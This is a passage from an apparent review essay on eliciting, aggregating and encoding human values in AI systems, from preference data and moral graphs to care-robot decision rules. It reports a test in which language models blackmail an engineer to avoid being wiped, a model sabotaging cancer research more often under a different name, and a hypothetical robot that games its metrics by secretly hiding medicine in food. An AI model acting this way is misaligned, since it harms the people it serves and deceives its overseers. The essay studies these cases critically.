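An obvious remedy is to ask people again when their choices and reasons conflict. Liscio (2024), in *Context-Specific Value Inference via Hybrid Intelligence*, points out that such a conflict may mean software has misread someone's reason, or that the person does not act on her values. In the first case she can correct the software, and in the second she may want to reconsider her choice. The researchers simulated part of this process by giving a language model the annotators' labels for residents whose choices and reasons conflicted most, as if those residents had corrected it first. This worked no better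 than starting with residents picked at random. The simulation couldn't test whether people would change their minds when they saw the conflict, which is probably the more valuable part of asking them.

### Preferences as a substitute for values

Developers who use preference-based training mostly do not use people's reasons for their preferences. The audit by Smart and colleagues found that preferences were by far the most common proxy for values in the literature it covered. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) describes the underlying assumption, which is that a machine aligned with preferences is also aligned with values.

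Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject this. They argue that a preference shows that someone ranks one option above another but not why, so it gives little guidance about new options. Suppose a Frisian resident prefers local schemes run by residents to large-scale generation in a few places, and the municipality proposes a large wind farm that residents would own. She may welcome the wind farm if her preference comes from caring about self-determination, but she will probably oppose it if the same preference comes from caring about the landscape.

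Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object to giving every option a score. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy, where she risks severe poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to say that either is better, yet not find them equally good. If they were equal, a slightly higher salary abroad should settle the matter, and it may not. A reward model can't represent this, because its scores must either rank one option higher or make the two equal. They instead describe a decision in three stages: a person evaluates the options by each of her values separately, weighs those values against one another as far as she can, and then decides. A system that followed these stages could tell her that the choice is hard and leave it to her.

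Another difficulty is that people often form preferences while choosing. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a system judged only by whether it satisfies preferences may do well by changing what people want.

Edelman and colleagues add that observed choices reflect impulse, addiction and social pressure as well as values. Someone who puts her career before her relationships looks the same in the data whether she is ambitious or afraid of disappointing her parents.

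There is still a good case for preference data. Comparisons are quick to give, and a reward model condenses thousands of them into a function an optimiser can use. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that such functions are useful largely because they are compact, and that the assumption behind them has been "wildly successful" in economics. Preference data also counts people who can't explain themselves well. Stated reasons can be invented afterwards, and a resident who writes "nature" may just not want a turbine near her house. When she divides points among the options, however, giving more to one leaves fewer for the others.

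Economists have tried to repair preferences by leaving out choices made under addiction, or by estimating what people would choose with full information. Edelman and colleagues reply that somebody must then decide what counts as addiction or full information, and that preferences can't settle this. They are right, but their own thick models need similar judgements, so the objection doesn't favour those models. The better argument for recording reasons is that they help when the options change, as in the wind farm example. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves consider reward learning suitable for narrow tasks, in which people are willing to trade everything off on one scale. Choosing the clearer of two summaries is probably such a task, but advising someone about an abortion is not.

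### Values cards and the moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), of the Meaning Alignment Institute, used that question, among others, to test an alternative in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. If you are picking a restaurant in which to reconnect with an old friend, wanting one intimate enough for a real conversation reflects what you cherish, while needing one that is open is only a practical requirement.

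In one method, a chatbot interviews each participant about how an AI model should answer a particular request, and turns the answers into a "values card", which lists what the person would pay attention to when choosing a good response. One request came from a Christian girl who was considering an abortion and asked what she should do. Participants' criteria included whether the reply helped her make her own choice without imposing another agenda, and whether it helped her find people with more wisdom and life experience. One reply could meet both criteria, even though the values sound like opposing sides in a political argument when they are stated as "freedom" and "authority".

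Participants then see two cards for the same request and judge which is wiser. Each entry in the resulting "moral graph" consists of a context and two cards, one of which participants judged wiser in that context. The cards judged wiser are meant to guide the model.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive requests. Of these participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value was not voted the wisest. Cards from women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked highest, although nobody had designated them experts.

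The fairness result is encouraging, because any way of combining values has losers and it matters whether they accept the outcome. But participants can feel well represented by a card that a chatbot has worded more attractively than they could, and three requests cover very little of what a general-purpose assistant is asked. The study also didn't train a model, so it doesn't show that training on a moral graph would produce better behaviour than training on ordinary preference data.

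### Reading values from conversation

Interviews take effort, and many people already tell chatbots a great deal about their lives. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, January 2026) examined what happens when a language model infers values from ordinary chat. Twenty people talked with a chatbot for a month, each writing about 159 messages on average. In a two-hour interview, each person then saw a map of the topics and values the model had extracted, replies it had written as if it were them, and its explanations of what they valued. Participants also completed Schwartz's 57-item portrait questionnaire, which the model tried to fill in on their behalf.

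By the end, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval for that share is wide, from about 43% to 82%. Participants liked seeing themselves from outside, and accepted the imitations most readily when the model expressed things as strongly as they would have. They objected when it gave too much weight to a passing remark, missed cultural nuance or fell back on stereotypes.

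In a separate check, the model's predictions agreed moderately with people's own questionnaire answers for the broad groups of values, but the model overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition. This may be because people chat about their plans but rarely mention customs they take for granted, much as the Indian students who lived with water shortages seldom mentioned saving water. If so, longer conversations wouldn't necessarily correct the error.

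A person's belief that a chatbot understands her is weak evidence that it does. Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system uses its apparent understanding of someone's values to mislead her. Even without bad intentions, a persuasive but wrong profile of a person's values would be a problem, because she might stop correcting it.

### Voting can go round in circles

Suppose, though, that the estimates are perfect. Ruth, Omar and Lena share a house with an AI system that watches for falls, and they rank three values as follows:

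| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Privacy | Safety | Autonomy |
| Omar | Safety | Autonomy | Privacy |
| Lena | Autonomy | Privacy | Safety |

Of three housemates, Ruth and Lena put privacy above safety, Ruth and Omar put safety above autonomy, and Omar and Lena put autonomy above privacy. These majority preferences form a loop, so whichever value the system puts first, two of the three housemates would prefer another.

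Holding the votes one after another only hides this loop. If the housemates vote on privacy against safety first, privacy wins and then loses to autonomy. If they start with safety against autonomy, privacy wins overall. The value left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the order decides the result. Averaging the ranks doesn't help either, because each value has an average rank of 2. A moral graph could contain the same kind of loop, since it also relies on people comparing two values at a time.

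### What averaging does to a minority

Scores contain more information than ranks, but the group still has to choose how to combine them. For example, ten people in a building might rate how much weight the system should give to privacy, from 0 to 10, with nine saying 2 and the tenth saying 10.

Lera-Leri (2024) studies how to combine different value systems into a consensus. The method, as *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026) describes it, has a parameter *p* that ranges from a utilitarian principle to an egalitarian one. For a single score, the consensus is the number *x* that minimises

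|*x* − *x*<sub>1</sub>|<sup>*p*</sup> + |*x* − *x*<sub>2</sub>|<sup>*p*</sup> + … + |*x* − *x*<sub>10</sub>|<sup>*p*</sup>

where *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>10</sub> are the residents' scores. With *p* = 1, this gives the median, and with *p* = 2 the ordinary average. As *p* grows towards infinity, only the largest gap matters, and the consensus moves to the midpoint between the extremes.

| Rule | Consensus if the tenth resident says 10 | Consensus if she says 6 |
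|---|---|---|
| *p* = 1 (utilitarian) | 2 | 2 |
| *p* = 2 (average) | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| *p* = ∞ (egalitarian) | 6 | 4 |

Under the utilitarian rule, the tenth resident's answer moves the average only slightly, so a system that follows it will still watch her nearly as closely as it watches everyone else. The egalitarian rule gives her answer more influence, but leaves the other nine with three times as much weight on privacy as they asked for. It also rewards exaggeration. If she really thinks 6 but says 10, she shifts the consensus from 4 to 6, which is what she wanted. Liscio and colleagues warn that under an egalitarian principle a single false report can significantly change the outcome.

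Mathematics can describe these effects, but choosing *p* is a normative decision because it depends on how much a majority should be allowed to impose on one person. A developer who just takes the average makes that decision without consulting anyone.

Sometimes the group can avoid the choice by reaching more than one agreement. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* describes a way to compute separate agreements for different groups and tests it on the Frisian estimates, so any errors in those estimates carry over into its results. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that learns the groups and their value systems together. In the building, the system could follow one setting in nine flats and another in the tenth, but the shared hallway would still need a single setting.

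### Deliberation and public input

People can also talk before they vote. Suppose Lena learns that the fall detector deletes its images within seconds, and moves safety above privacy. Safety now beats each of the other values by two votes to one, and the loop disappears. Lena changed her ranking for a reason, whereas a formula would only have combined the original rankings. Talk can also produce agreement for worse reasons, for example if Omar is louder than the others. Liscio and colleagues note that discussion on unmoderated online platforms is often poor because of polarisation and a lack of inclusivity, and suggest that AI moderators could help.

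They would also have AI agents check the results with the people concerned. In their example, a citizen called Amber takes part in an online debate about Covid-19 rules, and her estimated values differ sharply from the group's. The list of values may lack one she cares about, the software may have estimated her values wrongly, or she may dispute that she differs from the group. Each of these possibilities requires returning to a different step. Amber's values may also really differ from the group's, in which case the agent has no error to fix.

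In 2023, Anthropic sought public input on a large scale, using an online platform called Polis to collect principles for a constitution, the written list that guides a model's training. According to Klingefjord and colleagues, participants submitted statements and voted on each other's, and the platform favoured those with broad support across different groups of voters. This method, called bridging, can rank statements differently from a simple vote count. Suppose 80 voters belong to one group and 20 to another. A statement supported by 90% of the larger group and 10% of the smaller one gets 74 votes, while a statement supported by 65% of each group gets 65. Bridging favours the second statement even though it has fewer votes.

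Bridging protects minorities better than a plain majority vote, but it also favours vague statements. The exercise produced statements such as "The AI should always do the right thing", which people can support whatever they think the right thing is. Another statement was that the AI should actively rectify historical injustices, and another was that it should remain unbiased and state only proven facts. If a user asks whether a university should favour applicants from groups it once excluded, those two principles may well conflict, and the votes don't establish which should prevail. Klingefjord and colleagues had every reason to pick weak examples because they were promoting a rival method, but the problem they identified is real.

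Their own exercise did better on this point because participants compared values for a specific request. They also said they came away with a clearer idea of what mattered to them. However, each of them reflected with a chatbot and never had to answer another participant, so the exercise combined private reflection with voting and did not test deliberation between people who disagree. Like every method here, it is also limited by the organisers' choice of whom to ask. A representative sample of Americans can't stand in for a model's users around the world.

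## How values become motives in an agent's decisions

A care robot brings a resident her evening medicine, and she refuses it. The robot can remind her later or call her family. Based on earlier interviews, the care home believes she values security slightly more than self-direction. The robot can't decide from that ranking alone, because a reminder leaves her in charge of her treatment while a call does more for her safety.

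Before her values can influence the robot's decisions, its designers have to give it a measurable proxy for each value, a weight for how much that value counts, and a rule for choosing among the options. According to *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, researchers frequently use proxies in the form of functions that score how far a norm promotes a value, but typically overlook the mathematics behind these functions.

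### Value taxonomies

Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, represent a value as a diagram that branches from an abstract idea down to facts a computer can check. They call it a value taxonomy and write it as *V* = (*N*, *E*, *I*):

- *N* is the set of nodes. Some are labels for abstract ideas, such as "fairness", and others are checkable properties.
- *E* is the set of arrows, each of which runs from a more general idea to a more specific one.
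- *I* gives each node an importance, which in their examples runs from −1 (opposed) to 1 (of utmost importance). It can also leave a node's importance undefined.

Properties appear only at the ends of branches. A node can have two parents. For example, "equal treatment" can belong to both social justice and equality.

The main example is uHelp, an app through which people find help with everyday tasks, such as borrowing chairs for a party. A community of single parents in Barcelona understood fairness as balanced give and take, because they didn't want members who constantly asked for help but never offered it. That definition didn't suit a community whose volunteers support older people, who mostly ask for help, so fairness there meant sharing the work evenly among the volunteers. The taxonomy keeps both branches, and each community decides how important the properties at the ends of the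 branches are. The second community gives the give-and-take properties an importance of 0 and even sharing 0.9.

Abstract values need this kind of branching because the same value can support opposite conclusions. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) gives the example of a polluting factory. One person defends it because its jobs benefit the community, and another opposes it because its pollution harms the community.

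People rarely want to rate the importance of every node, so Osman and d'Inverno have software fill in the missing ratings. They require a parent node's importance to be an average of its children's. Two children at 0.8 and 0.7 give a parent at 0.75. This keeps the ratings consistent, but adding a trivial child makes the parent less important. For example, if autonomy includes refusing treatment, rated 1, and choosing the colour of one's cup, rated 0, autonomy gets 0.5.

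To assess behaviour, the model multiplies the importance of each property by how far the behaviour satisfies it, adds up the results and divides by the number of properties:

alignment = [*I*(*p*<sub>1</sub>) × *sd*(*p*<sub>1</sub>) + … + *I*(*p*<sub>*n*</sub>) × *sd*(*p*<sub>*n*</sub>)] ÷ *n*

Here *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>*n*</sub> are the properties and *sd* is the degree of satisfaction. Suppose a community satisfies "give and take" to degree 0.5 and "even sharing" to degree 0.9, and the importances of these properties are 1 and 0.5 respectively. Its alignment with fairness is (0.5 + 0.45) ÷ 2 = 0.475.

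Osman and d'Inverno call this a weighted average, but a true weighted average would divide by the sum of the weights. With their formula, a community that satisfied both properties perfectly would score only 0.75. If the designers left in a third property with an importance of 0, the score of 0.475 would fall to 0.317. This doesn't affect a machine that compares actions using one taxonomy, because the divisor is the same for every action. But the scores would mislead a regulator who set a pass mark of 0.5 for every community.

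### What the taxonomy keeps of Schwartz

Osman and d'Inverno compare their model with five features that Schwartz and Bilsky found in most definitions of values. The model matches four of them. For instance, its checkable properties describe desirable outcomes, and its importance scores rank the values. Averaging a node's children also resembles Schwartz's practice of scoring a broad value as the mean of its items.

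The model departs from the remaining feature, that values transcend situations. Schwartz assumes that the structure of values is fixed and people differ only in their priorities, whereas Osman and d'Inverno let the branches change too. They cite their own fieldwork, in which firefighters in Costa Rica had "categorically different" values from firefighters in Catalonia. The evidence is hard to assess without knowing how abstract the firefighters' answers were, because people who share a value often describe it through different practices.

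A larger difference is that a taxonomy's arrows only mean "more specific than". Schwartz's circle places power opposite universalism, so a designer can expect the two to conflict. A set of taxonomies puts them in separate diagrams, without showing how they relate.

### How far a norm serves a value

A care home may also want to know whether a rule, such as "call the family after two refusals", serves a value over time. *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) offers a way to measure this.

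They describe the world as a set of states and a set of actions that lead from one state to another. A norm changes where some actions lead. Without income tax, payday takes a worker from having *x* to having *x* plus her salary, and under a 20% tax it takes her to *x* plus 0.8 of her salary. For a person *α* and a value *v*, the function *Prf*(*s*, *s*′) states how much *α* prefers the new state *s*′ to the old state *s* as far as *v* is concerned, from −1 to 1. A path is a chain of such steps. The norm's alignment with the value is then:

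sum of *Prf*(*s*, *s*′) over every step of every path the norm allows ÷ total number of steps

A positive result means that, under the norm, the world tends to move towards states that *α* prefers. Since there may be too many paths to list, Sierra and colleagues suggest sampling some at random and limiting their length.

Sierra and colleagues test the measure on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 6 if they cooperate and 3 if they defect. If only one defects, that player gets 9 and the other gets nothing. They compare no tax, a flat tax of one-third, and a graduated tax that takes 3 from a gain of 6, 5 from a gain of 9, and nothing from smaller gains. One of their proxies for inequality is the gap between the players' total gains divided by the larger total, so *Prf* is the fall in inequality at each step.

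To illustrate one step of the calculation, suppose both players cooperated in the first round. In the second, *α* cooperates again and *β* is equally likely to cooperate or defect.

| Tax | Totals after round one | If *β* cooperates | If *β* defects | Average *Prf* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 and 6 | 12 and 12 (*Prf* 0) | 6 and 15 (*Prf* −0.60) | −0.30 |
| Flat | 4 and 4 | 8 and 8 (*Prf* 0) | 4 and 10 (*Prf* −0.60) | −0.30 |
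| Graduated | 3 and 3 | 6 and 6 (*Prf* 0) | 3 and 7 (*Prf* −0.57) | −0.29 |

The graduated tax does slightly better, and the flat tax makes no difference because it shrinks both players' gains by the same proportion. Sierra and colleagues found the same order when they sampled 20,000 paths of ten games each. But all three norms tied under two other definitions, which combined equality with *α*'s own gain. A fourth definition, which counted only *α*'s gain, ranked no tax first and the graduated tax last. The software would accept this definition under the label "equality", though few people would call it that.

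Under the first definition, the measure depends only on the first and last states of a path, because each step's score is a fall in inequality, so rises and falls along the way cancel out. If one player is destitute for eight rounds and catches up in the tenth, the path scores the same as one with equality throughout. Sierra and colleagues suggest that the variance of the scores might also be informative, and it would distinguish these two paths.

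They also assume that every transition is equally likely, and acknowledge that this is unrealistic. The assumption matters because many norms work by changing what people choose. If a tax led players to stop defecting, the model would not count that as a benefit of the tax. Montes and Sierra (2020) extend the model with ideas of equilibrium and optimality from game theory.

### The care robot's choice

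Both of these formulas assess behaviour or norms. An assessment becomes a motive when the agent calculates the scores for its options before it acts and lets them affect its choice.

Suppose the designers score the robot's options as follows.

| Option | Security | Self-direction |
|---|---|---|
| Remind her later | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Call her family | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Let *w* be the weight on security, so that 1 − *w* is the weight on self-direction. The reminder scores 0.2*w* + 0.9(1 − *w*) = 0.9 − 0.7*w*, and the call scores 0.9*w* + 0.1(1 − *w*) = 0.1 + 0.8*w*. The scores are equal when *w* = 0.8 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.53. The robot reminds her if *w* is lower than that and calls her family if it is higher.

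The care home knows only that she puts security first, which fits any weight on security above 0.5. At 0.51 the robot reminds her, and at 0.6 it calls. Osman and d'Inverno say that designers can easily translate rankings into numbers. They can, but here the robot's action depends on which number they choose.

The scores matter as much as the weight. If her family lives an hour away and calling them scores only 0.7 for security, the weight at which the robot's decision changes rises from 0.53 to about 0.62. A robot with a weight of 0.55 would then reverse its decision, although her values haven't changed. The medicine matters too, since missing a vitamin tablet is much less dangerous than missing insulin.

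Now suppose the robot can also ask a nurse to drop in, which scores 0.5 on both values. The choice depends on the rule.

| Rule | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum, security 0.5 | Reminds her (0.55, against 0.50 for each alternative) |
| Weighted sum, security 0.6 | Calls her family (0.58, against 0.50 for the nurse and 0.48 for a reminder) |
| At least 0.4 on both values | Asks the nurse |
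| Security first, self-direction only to break ties | Calls her family |
| Self-direction first, security only to break ties | Reminds her |

A robot that uses the weighted sum will never ask the nurse. That option scores 0.5 whatever the weights are, while the better of the other two always scores at least 0.52. Adjusting the weights therefore can't make the robot choose this compromise.

Minimum thresholds allow compromises, but a tiny difference in score can rule out an option. With a threshold of 0.4, the robot would reject the nurse's visit if it scored 0.39 for security. When no nurse is on duty, neither remaining option reaches 0.4 on both values, so the robot needs a fallback, such as referring the decision to staff.

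Strict priority suits people who can rank values but not weigh them. Three doctors at Hospital del Mar in Barcelona told Osman and d'Inverno that justice came first, then avoiding harm, then autonomy, then doing good. Under a strict version of this order, the robot would respect the refusal if it classed the medicine as doing good, but might override the refusal if it classed a missed dose as harm. Strict priority also means that a tiny difference on a higher-ranked value can outweigh a large difference on a lower one. With security first, an option scoring 0.91 for security and 0 for self-direction beats one scoring 0.90 for both.

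Treating small differences as ties helps, but it can produce a loop like the one among the three housemates. For example, three options might score 0.90, 0.86 and 0.82 for security and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for self-direction, with gaps of up to 0.05 treated as ties. The second option ties with the first on security and beats it on self-direction, and the third beats the second in the same way. But the first beats the third on security, because the gap between them is 0.08.

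Gabriel's worry about maximising a total applies here, because in a weighted sum other values can outweigh the resident's right to refuse. It would be safer to set a minimum for self-direction that rules out calling her family without permission, and then use the weighted sum to choose among the remaining options.

### Agents built on Schwartz's circle

The care robot's two weights sum to 1, so raising one lowers the other. Some designers of simulated societies impose similar limits on all ten of Schwartz's values, although Jensen (2018) observes that many value-based simulations use Schwartz's theory only minimally.

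Heidari, Jensen and Dignum, in *Simulations with Values*, give each agent an importance from 0 to 100 for each value. Two conditions keep these numbers consistent with the circle. The importances of values that are *k* places apart may differ by at most *k* × *c*, where *c* is a constant they prefer to set at 20. The importances of two opposite values, if the agent uses both, must add up to between 100 − *c*/2 and 100 + *c*/2. With *c* at 20, an agent with universalism at 70 must have the opposite value, power, between 20 and 40.

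Security and self-direction are opposites in this model. If the resident's security is 50, her self-direction can be anywhere from 40 to 60. The robot with two options calls her family whenever her self-direction is below about 44.

These conditions are stricter than Schwartz's evidence supports. He found patterns across many people, which not every individual has to fit. A person can care a great deal about both security and independence. In the raw questionnaire ratings that Borg and Bardi analysed, most pairs of values correlated positively.

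Heidari and colleagues also raise a value's priority the longer the agent neglects it. Each value has a "water tank" that drains by 5 at every time step. Acting on the value adds (100 − *τ*) × *σ* to the tank, where *τ* is the value's importance and *σ* reflects how much the action matters. The value's priority is 100 × (*τ* − *λ*) ÷ *τ*, where *λ* is the tank's level. Tanks for more important values fill more slowly, so the agent has to act on those values more often.

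If the care robot worked this way, with security at 60, self-direction at 40, both tanks at 30 and *σ* at 0.2, it would respond to a refusal on each of five days by calling, calling, reminding, calling and reminding. Such swings are plausible in people. Tzeng and Dignum describe an employee who values honesty but withholds information from a client during a negotiation, and argue that people tend to return to their values over longer periods. The same mechanism is alarming in a care robot because the resident would get a different response to the same refusal depending on what the robot did the day before.

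Heidari and colleagues built the tanks for simulated people and tested them in a fishing village whose residents choose jobs, attend events and donate money. When universalism was high (70) and power low (20), residents donated and nearly all the fishing jobs were filled. When power was high (80) and universalism low (30), residents held as many commercial events as the rules allowed. The designers had built in much of this by listing fishing and donating as ways to satisfy universalism. A less direct and more interesting result is that fewer people fished when power was high, so the factory had less fish to process and more villagers took jobs elsewhere.

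Language models can act on values without such explicit weights. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed 25 agents running on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, in a simulated community. The agents worked in factories, shared the output, and could give each other resources or attack each other. The researchers used prompts to strengthen or remove one of Schwartz's values at a time. Removing benevolence or security soon made the population collapse, and strengthening power or stimulation kept it low. Removing tradition produced a brief boom. Removing benevolence from about a quarter of the agents was enough to change the outcome abruptly.

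The setting probably favours benevolence. At the start, the factories could produce at most just under 25 units a day, while the 25 residents consumed about one unit each, so there wasn't enough for everyone. Groups of workers also produced more than individuals. Even so, the experiment gives designers a reason to test an agent's values in a group, since an agent that behaves acceptably alone may do damage when many others share its priorities.

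### Do some values always conflict?

*On Conforming and Conflicting Values* (Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues, 2019) defines conflict between values by the effects of actions. Each value has a level that an action can raise, lower or leave unchanged. Two values conflict in a situation if an action raises one and lowers the other. Someone who values both frugality and quality faces a conflict when a flimsy table costs $100 and a sturdy one costs $200. If the shop halves the price of the sturdy table, buying it serves both values.

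Two values conflict *inherently* if, in every situation, any action that affects either value raises one and lowers the other. Chhogyal and colleagues prove that if values *b* and *c* both inherently conflict with *a*, then *b* and *c* always rise and fall together, because each moves in the opposite direction to *a*. They conclude that *b* and *c* are the same value, so each value has at most one inherent opposite.

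The proof doesn't establish that any inherently conflicting pairs of values exist. The paper's examples are a free market and a regulated economy, and the pro-choice and pro-life positions on abortion. Even the second pair is doubtful, because a single action that advances both positions is enough to show that the conflict isn't inherent. Free childcare would make it easier for some women to continue a pregnancy without taking any choice away from them, and many people on both sides would see that as progress.

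Opposite values on Schwartz's circle don't inherently conflict. Power is opposed to both universalism and benevolence, so if these conflicts were inherent, universalism and benevolence would have to be the same value. Security and self-direction are also opposites, but they can rise together. For example, if the resident refuses her tablets because they are hard to swallow, the robot could offer her a syrup, which would protect her health and respect her choice. Designers should treat opposition on the circle as a warning that conflict is likely, and then look for options that avoid it, because adjusting the weights on the values doesn't create new options.

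### What a list of numbers leaves out

*Building Socio-Affective Artificial Intelligence for Interactive Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) describes Schwartz's values as a circular continuum but represents a person's priorities as ten weights between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. These weights don't record which values are next to each other on the circle. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), a test of AI agents' values, stresses that in Schwartz's theory a value's significance depends partly on its position among the others.

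Suppose all ten weights start at 0.10, and a system learns that someone cares more about benevolence than it thought. It raises that weight to 0.28 and lowers the others equally, to 0.08 each. Universalism, which is next to benevolence on Schwartz's circle of values, has then fallen as much as power, which is across the circle. But Schwartz's theory suggests that evidence of benevolence should make universalism more likely and power less likely. A designer could keep the list of weights and use the circle as a starting expectation that evidence about the individual can override. This would preserve the information about how values relate while still allowing for people with unusual values, whom the fixed limits of Heidari and colleagues rule out.

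The length of the list also affects how much weight each value gets, even if nobody's priorities change. If ten values are weighted equally, universalism gets 10% of the total. The later list of 19 has three entries for universalism, so equal weighting gives it about 16%, while hedonism drops from 10% to about 5%.

### Is a weight a motive?

Raising the robot's weight on security from 0.5 to 0.6 makes it call the family instead of reminding the resident. In that sense the weight motivates the robot, but psychologists mean more by motivation. Noriega and Plaza, in *Four Settings and a Proposal*, quote Schwartz's description of values as beliefs "linked inextricably to affect" that refer to goals which "motivate action".

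A person who values security checks the locks and notices the loose carpet before anyone trips, but the weight a robot gives to security has no effect until the software presents options. The water-tank model comes closer to describing a motive, because pressure builds even when nothing happens. It also distinguishes between reasons for the same act. A villager who becomes a captain to be close to nature fills his universalism tank but not his power tank, whereas a weighted sum would count both values because the job serves both.

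None of these models includes feeling. Osman and d'Inverno leave the link between values and emotion to future research. Chhogyal and colleagues mention that actions can arouse emotions by activating values, but represent this only as a number that goes up or down. The omission may not matter for a robot's choice about medicine, and a weight has the advantage that staff can read and change it. But a designer can't assume that a weight will give an agent the attention and persistence that feelings give people.

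*Analysing the combined health, social and economic impacts of the corovanvirus pandemic* (Dignum, Davidsson and colleagues, 2020) separates values from motives. Its simulated people have Schwartz's values and four motives from the psychologist David McClelland: achievement, affiliation, power and avoidance. Values give stable guidance, while the motives are always active. For example, someone may visit her grandparents to ask a question she could have texted, just because she wants a chat. The power motive in this model is a wish to manage without help. That is closer to Schwartz's value of self-direction than to his value of power, so a number labelled "power" could refer to either this wish or Schwartz's quite different value.

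The care robot example has a further mismatch. In Schwartz's theory, people who value self-direction want to make their own decisions, so a robot with that motive would try to make its own decisions and might resist instructions from staff. The designers want it to protect the resident's independence, which means serving someone else's value. Copying a person's value scores into a machine doesn't settle whether the machine should hold those values, as Zhang and colleagues' agents did, or serve the person who holds them.

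### When the stand-in is wrong

An agent acts on the stand-in even when the stand-in misrepresents the value. Osman and d'Inverno explain that fairness among the single parents means not asking for more help than one offers. But their formula requires the number of requests divided by the number of offers to be greater than 1, and satisfaction rises with that ratio. If the maximum ratio is 10, a member who asks ten times and offers once gets a perfect score of 1, and a member who asks once and offers ten times gets −0.9. An agent that maximised this score would ask for much more help than it offered, like the members the single parents wanted to keep out. The same formula appears in their conference paper, *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (2024).

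Heidari and colleagues' paper contains a similar error. Their priority formula gives the emptiest tank the highest number, but their formula for selecting a value picks the lowest. An agent that followed both would keep serving the value with the fullest tank. These are ordinary errors, and a worked example with a greedy member or an empty tank would expose either one. They are worth checking for because the written explanations around the formulas are correct, so a stakeholder who read only those explanations would approve.

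Correcting the sign doesn't stop people from exploiting the measure. Osman and d'Inverno imagine that uHelp first counts how often a member has been chosen to help. This is unfair to people who volunteer and never get picked, so the designers also count offers. But offering takes little effort, and a member could volunteer only for tasks she knows she won't get.

The care robot could do something worse and hide crushed tablets in the resident's yoghurt. Suppose its designers measure security by the share of doses she takes, and self-direction by how rarely the robot overrides a refusal. With the tablets hidden, she takes every dose and never refuses one, so this option gets a perfect score on both values. It therefore wins with any weights, passes any threshold and comes first in any order of priority.

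Better stand-ins and limits on the robot's actions would both help. Osman and d'Inverno allow for properties that limit actions, such as a rule that lying is never acceptable, and a designer could add a rule against hiding medicine in food. But such rules only prevent tricks the designer has thought of. If the robot used another trick, its records would still look excellent, so somebody should also ask the resident whether she knows what she is taking.

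## How language models are trained towards stated values

A care robot that uses a weighted sum has a number for security, which staff can read and change. A large language model instead uses billions of learned numbers that together determine which word is likely to come next, and nobody can identify the one that stands for honesty.

Suppose a company wants its writing assistant to be honest about people's drafts. A retired man uploads his first novel, which is dull, and asks whether to send it to literary agents. The company and the model's developer have four main ways to get him an honest answer, which they can combine.

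| Route | What goes in | What changes | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | An instruction such as "be frank about weaknesses" | Only the text the model reads | The model misinterprets the instruction, or other text outweighs it |
| Preference data | Judges' choices between pairs of replies | The model's learned numbers | The model learns what judges like instead of the value |
| Written principles | A document about honesty, and examples that follow it | The model's learned numbers | The model can recite the principle but doesn't act on it |
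| Activations | A pattern in the model's internal calculations that goes with frankness | Those calculations, while the model writes | The pattern stands for something else, such as harshness |

### Prompts

The company can put "be frank about weaknesses" in the instructions the model reads before every conversation. This takes effect immediately and costs almost nothing, but the model can misinterpret the instruction.

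*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with a fictional scenario from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. An AI agent with the goal of serving American interests learns from emails that a man called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Models that chose to blackmail him often reasoned that they couldn't serve American interests once they were wiped. After extra training, a model with the same goal wrote that it was meant to serve those interests "through legitimate means" and let the wipe go ahead. The prompt was the same both times, so its effect depended on what the model had already learned.

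A model's behaviour can also depend on details that should be irrelevant, such as its name. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the prompt had a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude". A company that renames its assistant may therefore lose some of the good behaviour the developer trained into it.

### Preference data

In preference-based training, the model learns from judges' choices, so nobody has to write the value down. Suppose six judges in ten prefer a flattering reply to the novelist and four prefer a frank one. In the common version of the reward model, flattery scores higher by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41. A model that only maximised the score would flatter every novelist, although four judges in ten preferred frankness. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which weakens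 this effect but doesn't reverse it. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, doesn't use a reward model, but Smart and colleagues point out that it still learns from preference data.

Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024), in *Value Imprint*, tried to find out which values these datasets contain. They searched nine journals, mostly in philosophy, for work on human values and grouped what they found into seven categories. Five researchers then labelled 6,501 items from a public Anthropic dataset, giving each item one category. Their agreement on a trial set of 200 items was 0.85, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level.

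| Category | Share of items |
|---|---|
| Information seeking | 37.0% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.8% |
| Duty and accountability | 9.5% |
| Civility and tolerance | 7.6% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.1% |
| Well-being and peace | 5.9% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.1% |

Obi and colleagues used these labels to train a classifier and ran it on all 338,704 items in the Anthropic dataset, 19,578 from an OpenAI dataset and 52,002 from Alpaca GPT-4-LLM. Information and knowledge dominated all three datasets. People checked 500 of the classifier's labels and found 84% correct.

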